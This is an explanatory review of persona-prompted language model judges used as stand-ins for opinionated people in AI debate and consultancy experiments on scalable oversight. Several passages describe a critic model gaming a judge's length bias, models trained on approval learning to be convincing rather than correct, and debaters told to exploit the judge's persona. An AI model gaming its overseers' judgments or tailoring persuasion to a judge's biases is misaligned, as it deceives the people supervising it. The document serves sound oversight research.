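# Persona-prompted language model judges as stand-ins for people with strong opinions

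## What is a persona-prompted judge, and what is it for?

A persona-prompted judge is a language model instructed to decide, as a particular person would, whether a contested claim is true. The description of that person, called the persona, gives details such as age, political leaning and beliefs, and sometimes a life story. Researchers mostly use these judges as stand-ins for opinionated people in tests of AI supervision, but some have proposed using them as actual supervisors.

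A persona-prompted judge is a language model that is given a description of a person and judges in that person's place. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports on human judges who assessed COVID-19 claims, including the true claim that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks do. One judge might be a 58-year-old conservative who thinks that the virus was man-made and that neither vaccines nor masks work. He follows an argument between two AI systems about the claim, asks them questions and gives a verdict. A persona-prompted model can do the same in his place. Its prompt begins by telling it that it is a 58-year-old man, then gives his politics, his schooling and his yes-or-no answers about vaccines and masks. The same model without the description is a plain judge.

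The man's answer is not obvious. He might accept the claim because it criticises a kind of mask. He might also reject it, reasoning that if no mask works, cloth masks cannot be worse than surgical ones. People who trust masks can misjudge the claim too, and Rahman and colleagues use it to illustrate how someone with a correct general belief can still get a specific claim wrong. A good stand-in for the sceptic would have to be right and wrong about the same claims as he is.

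### Why training an AI takes judges

Developers train language models partly on human judgments. A person compares answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind that person preferred. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) argues that human values are too complicated to write down as rules. Developers can instead ask people many questions and train on their answers. But people have biases and often lack the expertise or time to check an answer, so a model trained on their approval may learn to be convincing instead of correct.

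This gets worse as models improve, because their mistakes become harder to spot. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires.

Debate is one proposed solution. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested training two agents to argue against each other before a human, who picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The judge only has to decide whose claims hold up under criticism, rather than find the answer. The theoretical case rests on an analogy with complexity theory. A judge limited to a modest (polynomial) amount of computation can directly check answers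 to problems in NP, roughly those whose solutions have short proofs. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is a much larger class.

Whether real judges can do anything of the kind is an empirical question. In the one experiment that Irving and colleagues reported, the judge was a small image classifier that received only a few pixels from a picture. Having two agents compete to convince it raised its accuracy with six pixels from 59.4% to 88.9%. Debate research has therefore used stand-in judges from the start, though a pixel classifier is very different from a person with opinions.

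### Debate and consultancy, round by round

In the version that Rahman and colleagues ran, the judge first marks the claim true or false and gives a confidence from 0 to 100, before hearing any argument. Two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then take opposite sides. They present opening cases in the first round, rebuttals in the second and closing arguments in the third. In each round debater A speaks, then debater B, and the judge may question either of them. Both debaters can cite web sources from a pool that the researchers stocked with misinformation as well as sound articles, so that the false side also has something to quote. The judge has to rely on what the debaters say about those sources. At the end the judge gives a new verdict and confidence, and writes down a reason. A change of verdict, from true to false or from false to true, is a belief reversal.

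Consultancy is debate without the opponent. Researchers assign a side to a single AI system, the consultant, which argues for it and answers the judge's questions for three rounds before the judge decides. The assigned side is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant is right 50% of the time. This baseline comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023). *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) describes it as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the feedback does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The paper also concedes that the 50/50 assignment probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. When debate beats consultancy, the result may therefore reflect the danger of a lone advocate more than the strength of debate.

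Debate formats vary between teams. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) have both debaters write at the same time, because earlier work suggested that judges favour whoever speaks second. In an unrelated procedure, also called debate, several models discuss a problem and take a majority vote, with no judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this procedure from debate used for supervision.

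### What the judge believes beforehand

A judge's prior belief is what the judge believes about a topic before hearing any argument. The simplest reason to record it is that a judge who is right about 70% of claims after a debate may have been just as accurate before it.

Prior beliefs also affect how people judge related claims they know nothing about. Carro and colleagues built their test questions around this. They call a judge "grounded" if it starts with a true belief about the general topic, and "erroneous" if it starts with a false one. One of their topics is supersonic aircraft. Someone who thinks that no such aircraft ever existed will probably know nothing about American policy on them in the 1970s. But if asked to choose, they will lean on that general belief and favor the false statement that the policy concerned exploratory research over the true one that it restricted an existing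 market.

A judge also has to weigh the arguments, ideally from a neutral starting point. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that evaluators seldom start neutral, and that some of their expectations concern the AI. For example, someone a company pays to check a system may well assume that the system is good. In one of their studies, participants researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

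Irving and Askell suspected that debate acts as an amplifier. If a judge has biases but drops them once a debater points them out, the honest side should win. But if the judge welcomes misleading evidence and won't listen to the rebuttal, the winning strategy is to appeal to the judge's bias. There would then be a threshold of judging ability above which debate helps and below which it does harm. They offered this threshold as an intuition and said it could fail. But if it is even roughly right, experiments with neutral judges leave out the people for whom debate is most likely to go wrong.

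A judge's consistent lean matters more when its verdicts are used for training, because a model can learn to exploit it, whereas random mistakes tend to average out over many verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, saw this happen with a plain model judge on mathematics problems. One player solved the problem, a critic attacked the solution, and both learned from the judge's verdicts. In early runs the critic's attacks grew longer until it won almost every exchange, because the judge favoured length. When the critic had a word limit, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer than they did with no critic. A political lean in a human judge would presumably be just as easy to exploit, and a word limit would not remove it.

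### Why not just ask people?

Researchers use persona-prompted judges mostly because human judging is slow. Rahman and colleagues kept 896 sessions of about 11 minutes each, or about 164 hours of judging, to compare two procedures on one subject. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) needed over a thousand hours of annotators' time.

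Training needs far more verdicts than these experiments do. In the 2026 work on mathematics, the judge model gave eight separate verdicts on every attempt, and their average served as the reward. At that rate, a training run with, say, 10,000 attempts would need 80,000 verdicts. At 11 minutes each, they would take one person more than seven years of full-time work. Even without training a model, Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models.

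People with strong opinions are also hard to find. Rahman and colleagues wanted equal numbers of judges with mainstream and sceptical views on COVID-19. The recruitment platform had 39,736 eligible members, and 650 of them completed a survey of their beliefs, which cost $1,973. The researchers narrowed these to 158 and then to 68, half of them sceptics, and 51 of the 68 took part in the debates. All of them lived in the United States and spoke fluent English, and the researchers note that they do not represent the country's population. Finding people with a rarer combination of views would require screening even more candidates.

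A persona, by contrast, is a paragraph of text. A model can also judge the same claim under debate and then under consultancy with no memory of the first session, which no person can do. These advantages explain why researchers would like the model to judge as the person would, but they are not evidence that it does.

### Being right and being wrong in the same places

A persona-prompted judge can serve as a supervisor or as a stand-in for someone. A supervisor should be measured by its accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are factually correct. If the judge is a stand-in, the measure should be fidelity, which is how closely it matches that person's verdicts, errors and changes of mind.

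An invented example shows how much these can differ. The sceptic described earlier judges ten claims, each after a debate, and gets the first six right and the last four wrong. Three models prompted with his persona judge the same claims.

| Judge | Claims judged wrongly | Accuracy | Same verdict as the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 60% | (himself) |
| Model A | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 60% | 10 of 10 |
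| Model B | 7 | 90% | 7 of 10 |
| Model C | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% | 2 of 10 |

Model B is the best supervisor of the three but a mediocre copy of the man. A researcher who used it to find out whether debate helps sceptics would conclude that debate works very well on them, when the real man still gets four claims in ten wrong. Model A matches all the man's verdicts, so as a supervisor it would pass all his errors on to whatever it trained. Model C is the one to watch for in published results, because its accuracy matches the man's exactly even though it disagrees with him on eight claims out of ten. A similar average is therefore weak evidence of fidelity.

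The trade-off between accuracy and fidelity is partly arithmetic. If the person is right on a share *h* of true-or-false claims and the model on a share *m*, they can agree on at most 1 − |*h* − *m*| of them. With shares of 60% and 90%, the ceiling is 70%, which Model B reaches. Improving accuracy can raise or lower fidelity, depending on which mistakes are corrected. Correcting one of Model C's mistakes on claims 1 to 4, which the man got right, raises both, while correcting one of Model A's mistakes raises accuracy but lowers fidelity. Once a persona judge is more accurate than the person it copies, though, any further gain in accuracy lowers the ceiling on agreement.

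Agreement rates also need a baseline. If two judges are right 60% and 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on about 58% of claims (0.6 × 0.9 plus 0.4 × 0.1). An agreement rate in the sixties may therefore reflect very little knowledge of the person. Agreement on final verdicts also doesn't show whether the judges reached them in the same way. The person may have judged a claim false at first and changed their mind during the debate, while the model rated it true throughout.

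### Where the idea came from

Persona judges come from two largely separate lines of work. The older is in political science. In *Out of One, Many*, published in *Political Analysis* in 2023, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) turned the details of real respondents to American surveys into short first-person backstories, including each person's ideology, party, race, sex and age. They gave the backstories to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and had it complete a sentence about how that person voted, or list four words describing Democrats. They called the collected answers a silicon sample.

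The backstories were meant to fix a sampling problem. Without them, the model's answers reflect whoever writes on the internet. If *V* is a vote and *B* a backstory, the overall vote share is the sum over all backstories of *P*(*V* | *B*) × *P*(*B*). Argyle and colleagues took *P*(*B*) from a nationally representative survey and used the model only to estimate *P*(*V* | *B*). The accuracy of the vote share then depends on whether the model gets *P*(*V* | *B*) right for each sort of person. They called that property algorithmic fidelity, meaning that the patterns linking ideas, attitudes and circumstances in the model's output match those in the corresponding human groups.

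Simulated votes often matched real ones. In 2020 they matched for 97% of strong partisans but only 53% of pure independents, which is close to chance. The method did best where party affiliation nearly determines the vote. It was also cheap, at $29 for the study of word lists, and its inventors recommended it for piloting questions before putting them to real respondents. They did not claim that the model could simulate a specific individual, which a persona judge has to do when it is meant to reproduce one named participant's verdict on one claim after an argument.

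Aher and colleagues (2022) had a similar idea at about the same time. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, they re-ran classic experiments on simulated participants who differed only in surname and title. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) later gave reason for caution, though its task, a word-fluency exercise, did not involve opinions. Many of the 34 models tested came close to the human average, but none, alone or in combination, reproduced the full spread of human performance.

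The other line of work uses plain model judges. Khan and colleagues had people and models judge debates about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. With debate, the people reached 88% accuracy and the models 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without any help. Kenton and colleagues then replaced the people with weaker models as "stand-ins for human judges" to save money and time in an evaluation that used about 5 million model calls. These models imitated people only in knowing less or reasoning less well than the debaters. They had no assigned opinions, and few people have strong feelings about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. Rahman and colleagues combined the two lines by giving model judges their human participants' survey answers and having the models judge the same COVID-19 claims.

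## How is a persona given to a model judge?

Researchers usually write the persona into the prompt, ahead of the claim and the debate. It can range from one word to a 2,000-word life story, and some teams have also altered the model itself. These choices change how the judge behaves, so two studies of persona judges may have tested quite different things.

### From a party label to a life story

The simplest persona is a party label. *Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj et al., 2024) notes that ChatGPT gives the exact figure when asked for the US unemployment rate at the end of Obama's presidency. If it is first told to play a typical Democrat or Republican, it gives figures that are too high, much as partisans do in studies of people. A one-word label can therefore make the model get a fact wrong that it otherwise gets right. But the label is the same for every Republican, so a judge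 given nothing else can stand in for the party but not for a particular member.

A list of demographics narrows the persona to a type of person, and the format of the list affects the results. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) presented the same facts as a list of questions and answers, as a first-person biography ("I am a Republican") and as a second-person biography ("You are a Republican"). It measured the gap between how partisans rate their own party and how the other side rates it, on traits such as morality and intelligence. For the Democrats, the gap among real people was 1.63 points. With Mistral-Small, an open model, it was 0.05 for the question list, 0.18 for "I am" and 0.44 for "You are". Mixtral came closest to the human gap with the question list, so no format is best for every model.

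A prompt that lists only demographics leaves the model to infer the person's opinions, so some prompts state them directly. Chuang and colleagues add one opinion to the demographics, Rahman and colleagues add thirteen, and the basic prompt of Carro and colleagues consists of one belief with no demographics.

The thickest persona is a life story. Kang and colleagues worried that a model playing a Republican might answer as Democrats imagine Republicans answer. They call that shallow binding, and call it deep binding when the model answers as a real member of the group would. Their method has four steps:

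1. A base model, which has learned to continue text but has had no further training as an assistant, answers an open-ended question from an oral-history project. It then answers the next one with the whole interview so far in view. Kang and colleagues avoided chat models because their training tends to give them all the same voice, often liberal, professional and cautious.
2. A second model checks each answer and rejects it if it contradicts the story (a character born and raised in California who has always lived in another state) or contains stray text such as computer code.
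3. The researchers give the finished character a demographic survey.
4. They match characters to real survey respondents by demographics and put the study's questions to them.

This produced about 40,000 stories. With ten interview questions they averaged 2,107 words.

Kang and colleagues tested political misperceptions, where members and outsiders see a group differently. Besides the ratings of each party, they asked how willing each side would be to subvert democracy and what partisans believe the other side thinks of them. They scored the answers by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution of answers must shift to match the other and is zero when the two are identical.

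The main reported result is a match with human answers up to 87% closer, but that is a best case. Replacing the question list with life stories cut Mistral-Small's distance from human answers on the party ratings from 0.174 to 0.080 for Democrats and from 0.215 to 0.136 for Republicans. Anthology, an earlier method with shorter stories, had already reached 0.103 and 0.137, so the longer interview added almost nothing for Republicans. In two of the five models, Anthology came closer for Republicans. Consistency seems to matter at least as much as length. On the question of what partisans think the other side thinks of them, the checking step alone cut the distance by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

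The thinner personas also sometimes got the direction of an error wrong. Real partisans exaggerate how extreme the other side's ratings are, by 1.18 points on the Republican measure. Llama 3.1 gave 1.01 with life stories but −0.77 with the question list, which means it understated how extreme the ratings were. In a more elaborate method, models playing experts such as psychologists first wrote reflections on the life story, and GPT-4o then reasoned from them. This produced a gap between the parties close to the human one, but the answers varied so little that the standardised difference (the gap divided by the spread of answers) was 3.6 for Democrats, against 2.2 among people.

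Like the silicon samples, these characters stand in for groups answering questionnaires, not for one person judging an argument. Their life stories also don't describe real people, so a character who matches a real participant's age, income and party might not share that participant's views on vaccines.

### Changing the model instead of the prompt

As a model reads text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, its activations. Carro and colleagues tried to shift these directly, in three small open models. They wrote twenty characters, ten of whom they expected to hold true beliefs about science (an astronomer, a physicist) and ten false ones (a pessimistic artist, someone with a lifelong fear of flying). Each character answered 50 questions under three differently worded descriptions. The average activation over those answers, minus the average over the model's ordinary answers,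 gives a direction **v** that represents the character, scaled to length one. While the model judges, the researchers adjust its activations **h** in eight neighbouring layers:

**h** ← **h** − **v** · min(⟨**h**, **v**⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here ⟨**h**, **v**⟩ measures how far the activations already point towards the character. If that falls below the threshold *τ*, the formula raises it to *τ*, and otherwise it changes nothing. Carro and colleagues call this persona capping, though it sets a minimum. The method avoids the problem of a model ignoring its prompt, but it relies on guesses about who believes what. For example, giving a judge a fear of flying is a rather indirect way to make it wrong about supersonic aircraft.

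Fine-tuning changes the model permanently. Chuang and colleagues gave a model a survey statement with each respondent's demographics and trained it to produce that respondent's rating. They then prompted it for opinions on related statements. This training teaches the model how opinions vary with demographics across all respondents, so the prompt still has to describe the person to imitate. The training also requires survey data on the right subject. Another option is to build a judge from one person's past judgments, which a later section covers.

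### A real prompt, from top to bottom

Rahman and colleagues published their prompts in full. The prompt for a persona judge begins with nine facts about the participant, written in the second person: age, gender, the type of place they grew up in, politics, household income, ethnicity, primary language, education and religion. It then lists thirteen questions about COVID-19, each with the participant's yes-or-no answer. Two questions are about children and two are about plasma treatment. The other nine cover the origin of the virus, vaccines, masks, stay-at-home measures, spread by people without symptoms, hydroxychloroquine, blood types, long-term neurological effects and immunity from infection.

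One question about children is whether they face the same risk as adults, and the other is whether scientists are right that their risk is lower. If a participant said yes to both, as people in surveys sometimes do, the model gets a contradictory persona. The yes-or-no format also loses any "not sure" and doesn't distinguish a passing opinion from a lifelong conviction.

The rest of the prompt seems to describe a different person, and it includes no instructions for using the thirteen answers. It casts the model as a judge who must decide by "evidence-based reasoning" and keep "an analytical and objective tone". The model should count evidence as verified only if it comes with a source address, and should challenge any claim without a citation. Before giving its final verdict on a debate, it must work through eight steps, all of them about arguments, evidence and sources.

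In one published transcript, a human sceptic heard a consultant argue, wrongly, that air conditioning had not carried droplets of the virus. The sceptic asked why an infected person's air conditioner wouldn't have droplets in it, then remarked that the spread of COVID had been overrated and sided with the consultant. In another, a model with a sceptic's persona judged a claim about a vaccine trial. It asked why antibody levels 1.9 to 4.6 times those of recovered patients should count as a modest increase, then requested benchmarks from other vaccines. These are single examples about different claims, but the model's questions sound like a reviewer's, and nothing in them suggests a person who distrusts vaccines.

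A second problem affects comparisons with the plain judge. The plain judge's prompt makes it an "expert judge" and leaves out the rule about verified evidence. So when a persona judge and a plain judge differ in accuracy in this study, the persona isn't the only possible cause.

### Instructions that conflict

Carro and colleagues use a much shorter belief prompt. They give the judge a prior belief about a general topic, true or false, and instruct it to respond "authentically from this perspective" throughout. After the debate, they tell the judge to rely only on that belief and the arguments, set aside its general knowledge, and revise its view if the debate gives "sufficiently strong reasons". The judge also sees the answer it gave before the debate.

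Assigning beliefs made sense because, without them, Claude Sonnet 4, one of the judges, chose the right statement about 85% of the time before any debate, which left few mistaken judges to study. But the human participants were not told to forget what they knew.

Both prompts instruct the judge to think like a particular person, who may be biased, and to weigh the arguments well. The model can't do both when that person would weigh the arguments badly, and neither prompt specifies which instruction takes priority.

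If a judge with a sceptical persona accepts a true claim about vaccines, the debate may have persuaded it as it would have persuaded a real sceptic, or the model may have dropped the persona to follow the instruction to be objective. The verdict alone doesn't show which happened. A judge that keeps a false belief is just as hard to interpret, since it may be reproducing a real person's resistance to changing their mind or only following the word "authentically" in its prompt.

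The phrase about strong reasons also adds uncertainty. People differ in how much it takes to change their minds, and the model has to pick a threshold without guidance. The rate of belief reversals therefore depends partly on how the model interprets that phrase. I expect the COVID-19 prompt to increase judges' accuracy and reduce their fidelity, but only an experiment could show by how much.

To measure the effect of the instructions, an experiment would keep the persona fixed and vary only the instructions. Asking for a verdict before the debate, as Carro and colleagues do, also helps distinguish a judge that never adopted the persona from one that adopted it but abandoned it in response to the arguments. The judge prompts that Rahman and colleagues published present the debaters' arguments without first asking for a verdict.

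### Copying people, stating beliefs and informing debaters

A persona can copy a particular participant or be sampled. Rahman and colleagues copied their participants, so they could compare each judge's verdict with that of the person it copied. For some of their judges, Carro and colleagues drew one trait at random from each of five categories (disability, religion, race, gender and party). This gives 320 possible personas without recruiting anyone, but only averages can be compared with people. Random draws also ignore how traits go together. If every option is equally likely, the sample will contain about as many atheist lifelong Republicans as Christian ones, although Christians are far more common among American Republicans. The life stories fall in between, since their demographics match real respondents but the rest is invented.

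Researchers must also decide whether to state beliefs on the very topic being judged. Rahman and colleagues chose to do so, having GPT-4o pick claims close in meaning to the survey questions, up to 15 per participant. For example, one claim was that plasma treatment made severe patients worse, and the persona already contains two answers on whether plasma helps. If the judge agrees with its human counterpart, it may mostly have carried over an answer from its prompt. This is fine for a researcher who wants a judge with known views, but the agreement is weak evidence that the model understands the person.

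Carro and colleagues give the model a general belief in its prompt and ask about a more specific claim, so the model has to infer its answer from the belief. Models make this inference more readily than people do. Before the debate, the models' specific answers matched the general belief 87% of the time, while people's matched theirs 67% of the time.

The last choice is whether the debaters know who is judging. In the "public" version of the COVID-19 study, both debaters received the whole persona, with advice to use it "to your advantage". In the "private" version, they received none of it. Debaters also knew nothing about the human judges, so the private version is the fair comparison with people. The public version can be used to study what happens when a persuasive system knows its judge's politics and religion.

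Carro and colleagues hid the judge's belief from the debaters, but they also required each debater to argue consistently from the general belief behind its side. A judge who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will therefore always hear one debater argue from that premise, so hiding the belief matters less in this setup.

### Demographics or beliefs?

Before testing whether models make good use of demographics, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, used regression to measure how much of the variation in people's ratings of texts the raters' characteristics explained. Across ten datasets of ratings for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony, these characteristics explained at most 10.6% of the variation, while the texts themselves explained up to about 70%. By contrast, the characteristics recorded in a 2012 American election survey, which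 included attitudes, explained 72% of the variation in presidential votes.

Adding demographic characteristics to the prompt helped only a little, and not always. GPT-4's predictions explained 56% of the variation in one set of toxicity ratings without a persona and 53% with one. Personas helped more on survey questions where personal characteristics mattered more, and there the best models explained up to 81% as much variation as a regression trained on the real answers. So the main limit was how little demographics reveal about most judgments. Demographics probably predict a person's verdict on a contested claim after a debate better than their rating of a tweet, but less well than their vote.

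Chuang and colleagues compared personas based on demographics with personas based on beliefs. They used a 2018 survey in which 564 Americans rated 64 statements from −3 (certainly false) to +3 (certainly true), with no neutral option. A factor analysis put statements with correlated ratings into nine groups, such as the supernatural, health and partisan politics. The researchers then gave a model one of a person's ratings and had it predict others. The table shows the average error in points.

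| What the model received | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 1.68 | 1.46 | 1.43 | 2.05 |
| Demographics | 1.70 | 1.33 | 1.51 | 1.91 |
| One related belief | 1.48 | 1.19 | 1.33 | 1.90 |
| Demographics and one unrelated belief | 1.67 | 1.35 | 1.55 | 2.16 |
| Demographics and one related belief | 1.34 | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.60 |
| The same, plus the person's own answer | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 1.06 |

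Demographics alone helped two models and hurt the other two. A single related belief worked better than the full demographic list in all four, though only slightly in Llama, and an unrelated belief helped little or not at all. Adding demographics to a related belief reduced the error somewhat further, most clearly in Llama. Stating a belief in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will adopt it. Even when the prompt included the person's own answer, Llama's answers were still off by more than a point on average.

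The averages overstate how well the method works on controversial claims. For GPT-4o mini, adding a related belief to the demographics cut the error on supernatural topics from 1.46 to 1.00, but only from 1.41 to 1.37 on health and from 1.19 to 1.15 on partisan topics. The demographics already included political leaning, which may explain the small gain on partisan topics. Llama's error on health fell more, from 1.50 to 1.07.

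In the newest comparison, Carro and colleagues measured how often three small open models gave a pre-debate answer in line with the assigned belief. The rate was 58.0% with persona capping alone, not far above the 50% expected by chance. It was 76.3% with the stated belief alone, 77.9% with belief plus demographics, and 79.0% with all three. The differences among the versions with a stated belief were not statistically significant.

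This experiment couldn't show that demographics are useless once the belief is known, because the researchers drew the demographics at random. They therefore contained no information about the belief, and the models had no real person to match. The averages also hide an uneven result for one model, Gemma. With all three methods combined, it followed the false belief every time but the true one only 65.7% of the time, so part of its apparent success at following the assigned belief was a tendency to be wrong.

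Researchers could get better evidence by varying the COVID-19 prompt. They could remove the nine demographic facts from one version and the thirteen answers from another, then compare the verdicts each version produces with those of the participants it describes.

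## Do persona judges reach the same verdicts as the people they copy?

In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 study, persona judges reached the same verdicts as the people they copied about two-thirds of the time. After a debate, however, the same model matched those people just as often without a persona. The persona judges were also more accurate than the people, so in many of their disagreements the judge was right and the person was wrong.

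### How the people judged

The claims came from CheckCOVID, a dataset of statements about the virus labeled true or false based on journal articles. GPT-4o screened them against six requirements, including that the wrong answer was plausible, the wording didn't give away the truth, and a person's existing views could affect the verdict. The researchers then reviewed the remaining claims by hand and kept 121.

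To count as a sceptic, a recruit had to believe that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. All 68 recruits first judged claims under consultancy, and 51 of them later judged claims under debate.

| Procedure | Judges | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Mainstream | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate | Sceptical | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Debate | All | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
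| Consultancy | Mainstream | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Consultancy | Sceptical | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Consultancy | All | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The paper's abstract emphasises a different comparison, in which mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and sceptics only 4.7 points more accurate. The gain is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy and raised the sceptics'. Chance may also explain part of the difference. The sceptics' 4.7-point gain is not statistically significant (p = 0.2), and a regression that allowed for repeated verdicts by the same person found no significant difference between the two groups' gains (p = 0.13).

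Mainstream and sceptical judges differed mostly when the consultant argued the wrong side. Mainstream judges ended up agreeing with a wrong consultant in 85 of 119 sessions (71%), and sceptics in 59 of 111 (53%). When the consultant was right, mainstream judges agreed with it 86% of the time and sceptics 82%. People who distrust vaccines and masks may also be slower to trust a lone AI, though the study did not measure trust.

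In the reported results, debate corrected about 45% of the verdicts that started out wrong and reversed about 15% of those that started out right, with similar rates in the two groups. Confidence made more difference than group. Judges who started out wrong but rated their confidence at 70 or above switched to the right answer a third of the time, compared with 62% of those at 40 or below. A faithful copy of an opinionated person would have to be about as hard to correct as the confident judges were.

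Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated confidence and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and always answering "50%" scores 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy raised it from 0.266 to 0.335, which is worse than always answering "50%".

The version that Rahman and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, adds human judges on climate change. In it, debate's advantage over consultancy ranges from 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The 10-point advantage is for COVID-19, so the advantage for climate is about 4. Its accuracy figures for people and persona judges still come from the COVID-19 claims.

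The researchers picked the 51 debate judges from the 68 consultancy judges for their thoughtful engagement and well-articulated reasoning in the consultancy sessions. The 51 knew little more than the full group at the outset, since first verdicts were right 63.2% of the time before debate and 61.4% before consultancy. But a thoughtful person's advantage would show up in how they handle arguments, which is what the study compares. The 51 had also had practice by the time they judged debates. Some of debate's 10-point lead over consultancy could therefore come from better judges, and a fairer comparison would use only the consultancy sessions of the same 51 people.

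The selection may also have raised the agreement rates below. A model that weighs evidence step by step probably resembles a careful participant more than a careless one, so it may agree less often with ordinary sceptics.

### The models were more accurate with personas

GPT-4o argued both sides of every debate and also served as the judge, with and without personas. After debate, accuracy on the COVID-19 claims was as follows:

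| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| Plain GPT-4o | 69.8% |
| Plain Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with personas, hidden from the debaters | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with personas, known to the debaters | 78.5% |

The gain of 7.5 points or more is surprising because half of the personas were sceptics, and telling a model that it believes vaccines are unsafe should, if anything, make it less accurate about vaccines. The personas could still have helped indirectly, for example if a judge with an assigned background asks better questions. The instructions around the persona are a simpler possible explanation, because only the persona prompt includes the rule about verified evidence, in both debate and consultancy. A judge that challenges every claim without a source address might well catch a debater who has run out of sources. Rahman and colleagues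 did not report results for a plain judge with the same rule, so their figures can't separate the effect of the persona from that of the rule.

The gap between known and hidden personas is only 1.2 points. With 448 sessions on each side, that would be about five verdicts, which could easily be chance. Rahman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that persona judges show promise "particularly when debates are personalized to judge characteristics". Their prompts make the effect of personalization harder to isolate, because the debaters who were given the persona also got stricter instructions about evidence. They had to include a web address with every piece of evidence, and they could lose points for repeating a citation.

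Accuracy did not fall when debaters knew the judge's persona, even though a debater who knows that the judge is a conservative who distrusts vaccines could use this to make a falsehood more persuasive. The honest side had the same information, so any advantage may have cancelled out. The judges may also have been only partly in character, leaving the debaters little to exploit. The experiment did not test how tailored arguments would affect a real sceptic, because the debaters never saw a human judge's profile. Rahman and colleagues suggest that test as future work.

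### Agreement, claim by claim

The researchers gave a model judge each claim that a person had judged, followed the same procedure, and counted how often the two final verdicts matched.

| Procedure and judge | All | Mainstream | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, plain judge | 67.9% | 65.5% | 70.4% |
| Debate, persona judge | 66.1% | 67.2% | 64.8% |
| Consultancy, plain judge | 52.2% | 53.7% | 50.7% |
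| Consultancy, persona judge | 64.7% | 67.4% | 62.0% |

After debate, personas reduced overall agreement by eight sessions out of 448. They raised agreement with mainstream judges slightly and lowered it with sceptics by 5.6 points, though the drop with sceptics is also small enough to be chance. Still, personas should have helped most with sceptics, since a plain model presumably starts out closer to the mainstream view.

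Rahman and colleagues conclude from the table that debate "captures diverse human judgment patterns inherently", while consultancy needs personas to model people. Their evidence is that every agreement rate except the plain judge's after consultancy differs significantly from 50%. But 50% is too low a baseline, since two judges who are each right most of the time will agree more often than that anyway.

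### How much agreement accuracy alone would produce

On true-or-false claims, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose that the person is right on a share *p* of the claims and the model on a share *q*, that all claims are equally hard, and that the errors of one have nothing to do with the errors of the other. The expected agreement is then

*p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)

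After debate, people's accuracy, *p*, is 0.701. For persona judges whose personas the debaters didn't know, accuracy, *q*, is 0.773, which gives an expected agreement of 61.0%. They agreed with people 66.1% of the time, about 5 points more. For the plain judge, *q* is 0.698, which gives an expected agreement of 58.0%. It agreed with people 67.9% of the time, about 10 points more. The persona raised expected agreement by making the model more accurate, but it roughly halved the agreement that accuracy doesn't explain.

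The same figures show where the agreement came from. If *a* is the observed agreement, both judges are right on a share (*p* + *q* + *a* − 1) / 2 of the claims, and the other outcomes follow by subtraction. Out of every 100 sessions:

| Outcome after debate | Persona judge | Plain judge |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 57 | 54 |
| Only the person right | 13 | 16 |
| Only the model right | 21 | 16 |
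| Both wrong | 9 | 14 |

People were wrong in about 30 of these sessions. The plain judge was also wrong in 47% of them, and the persona judge in 31%. If the models' errors had been unrelated to people's, these rates would have been 30% and 23%, so the overlap was 17 points higher than expected for the plain judge but only 8 points higher for the persona judge. This is a serious shortcoming for a stand-in, because the persona judge gave the right answer in about seven out of ten sessions where debate left a person with the wrong one.

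The calculation's most doubtful assumption is that all claims are equally hard. Suppose that the person and the model are each right 90% of the time on half the claims, and that both guess on the other half. Each is then right on 70% of claims overall, and the formula for equally hard claims predicts 58% agreement. Actual agreement would be 82% on the easy claims and 50% on the hard ones, or 66% on average. Differences in difficulty could therefore explain most of the plain judge's 67.9% agreement and practically all of the persona judge's 66.1%, even if neither judge's verdicts reflected anything specific to the person.

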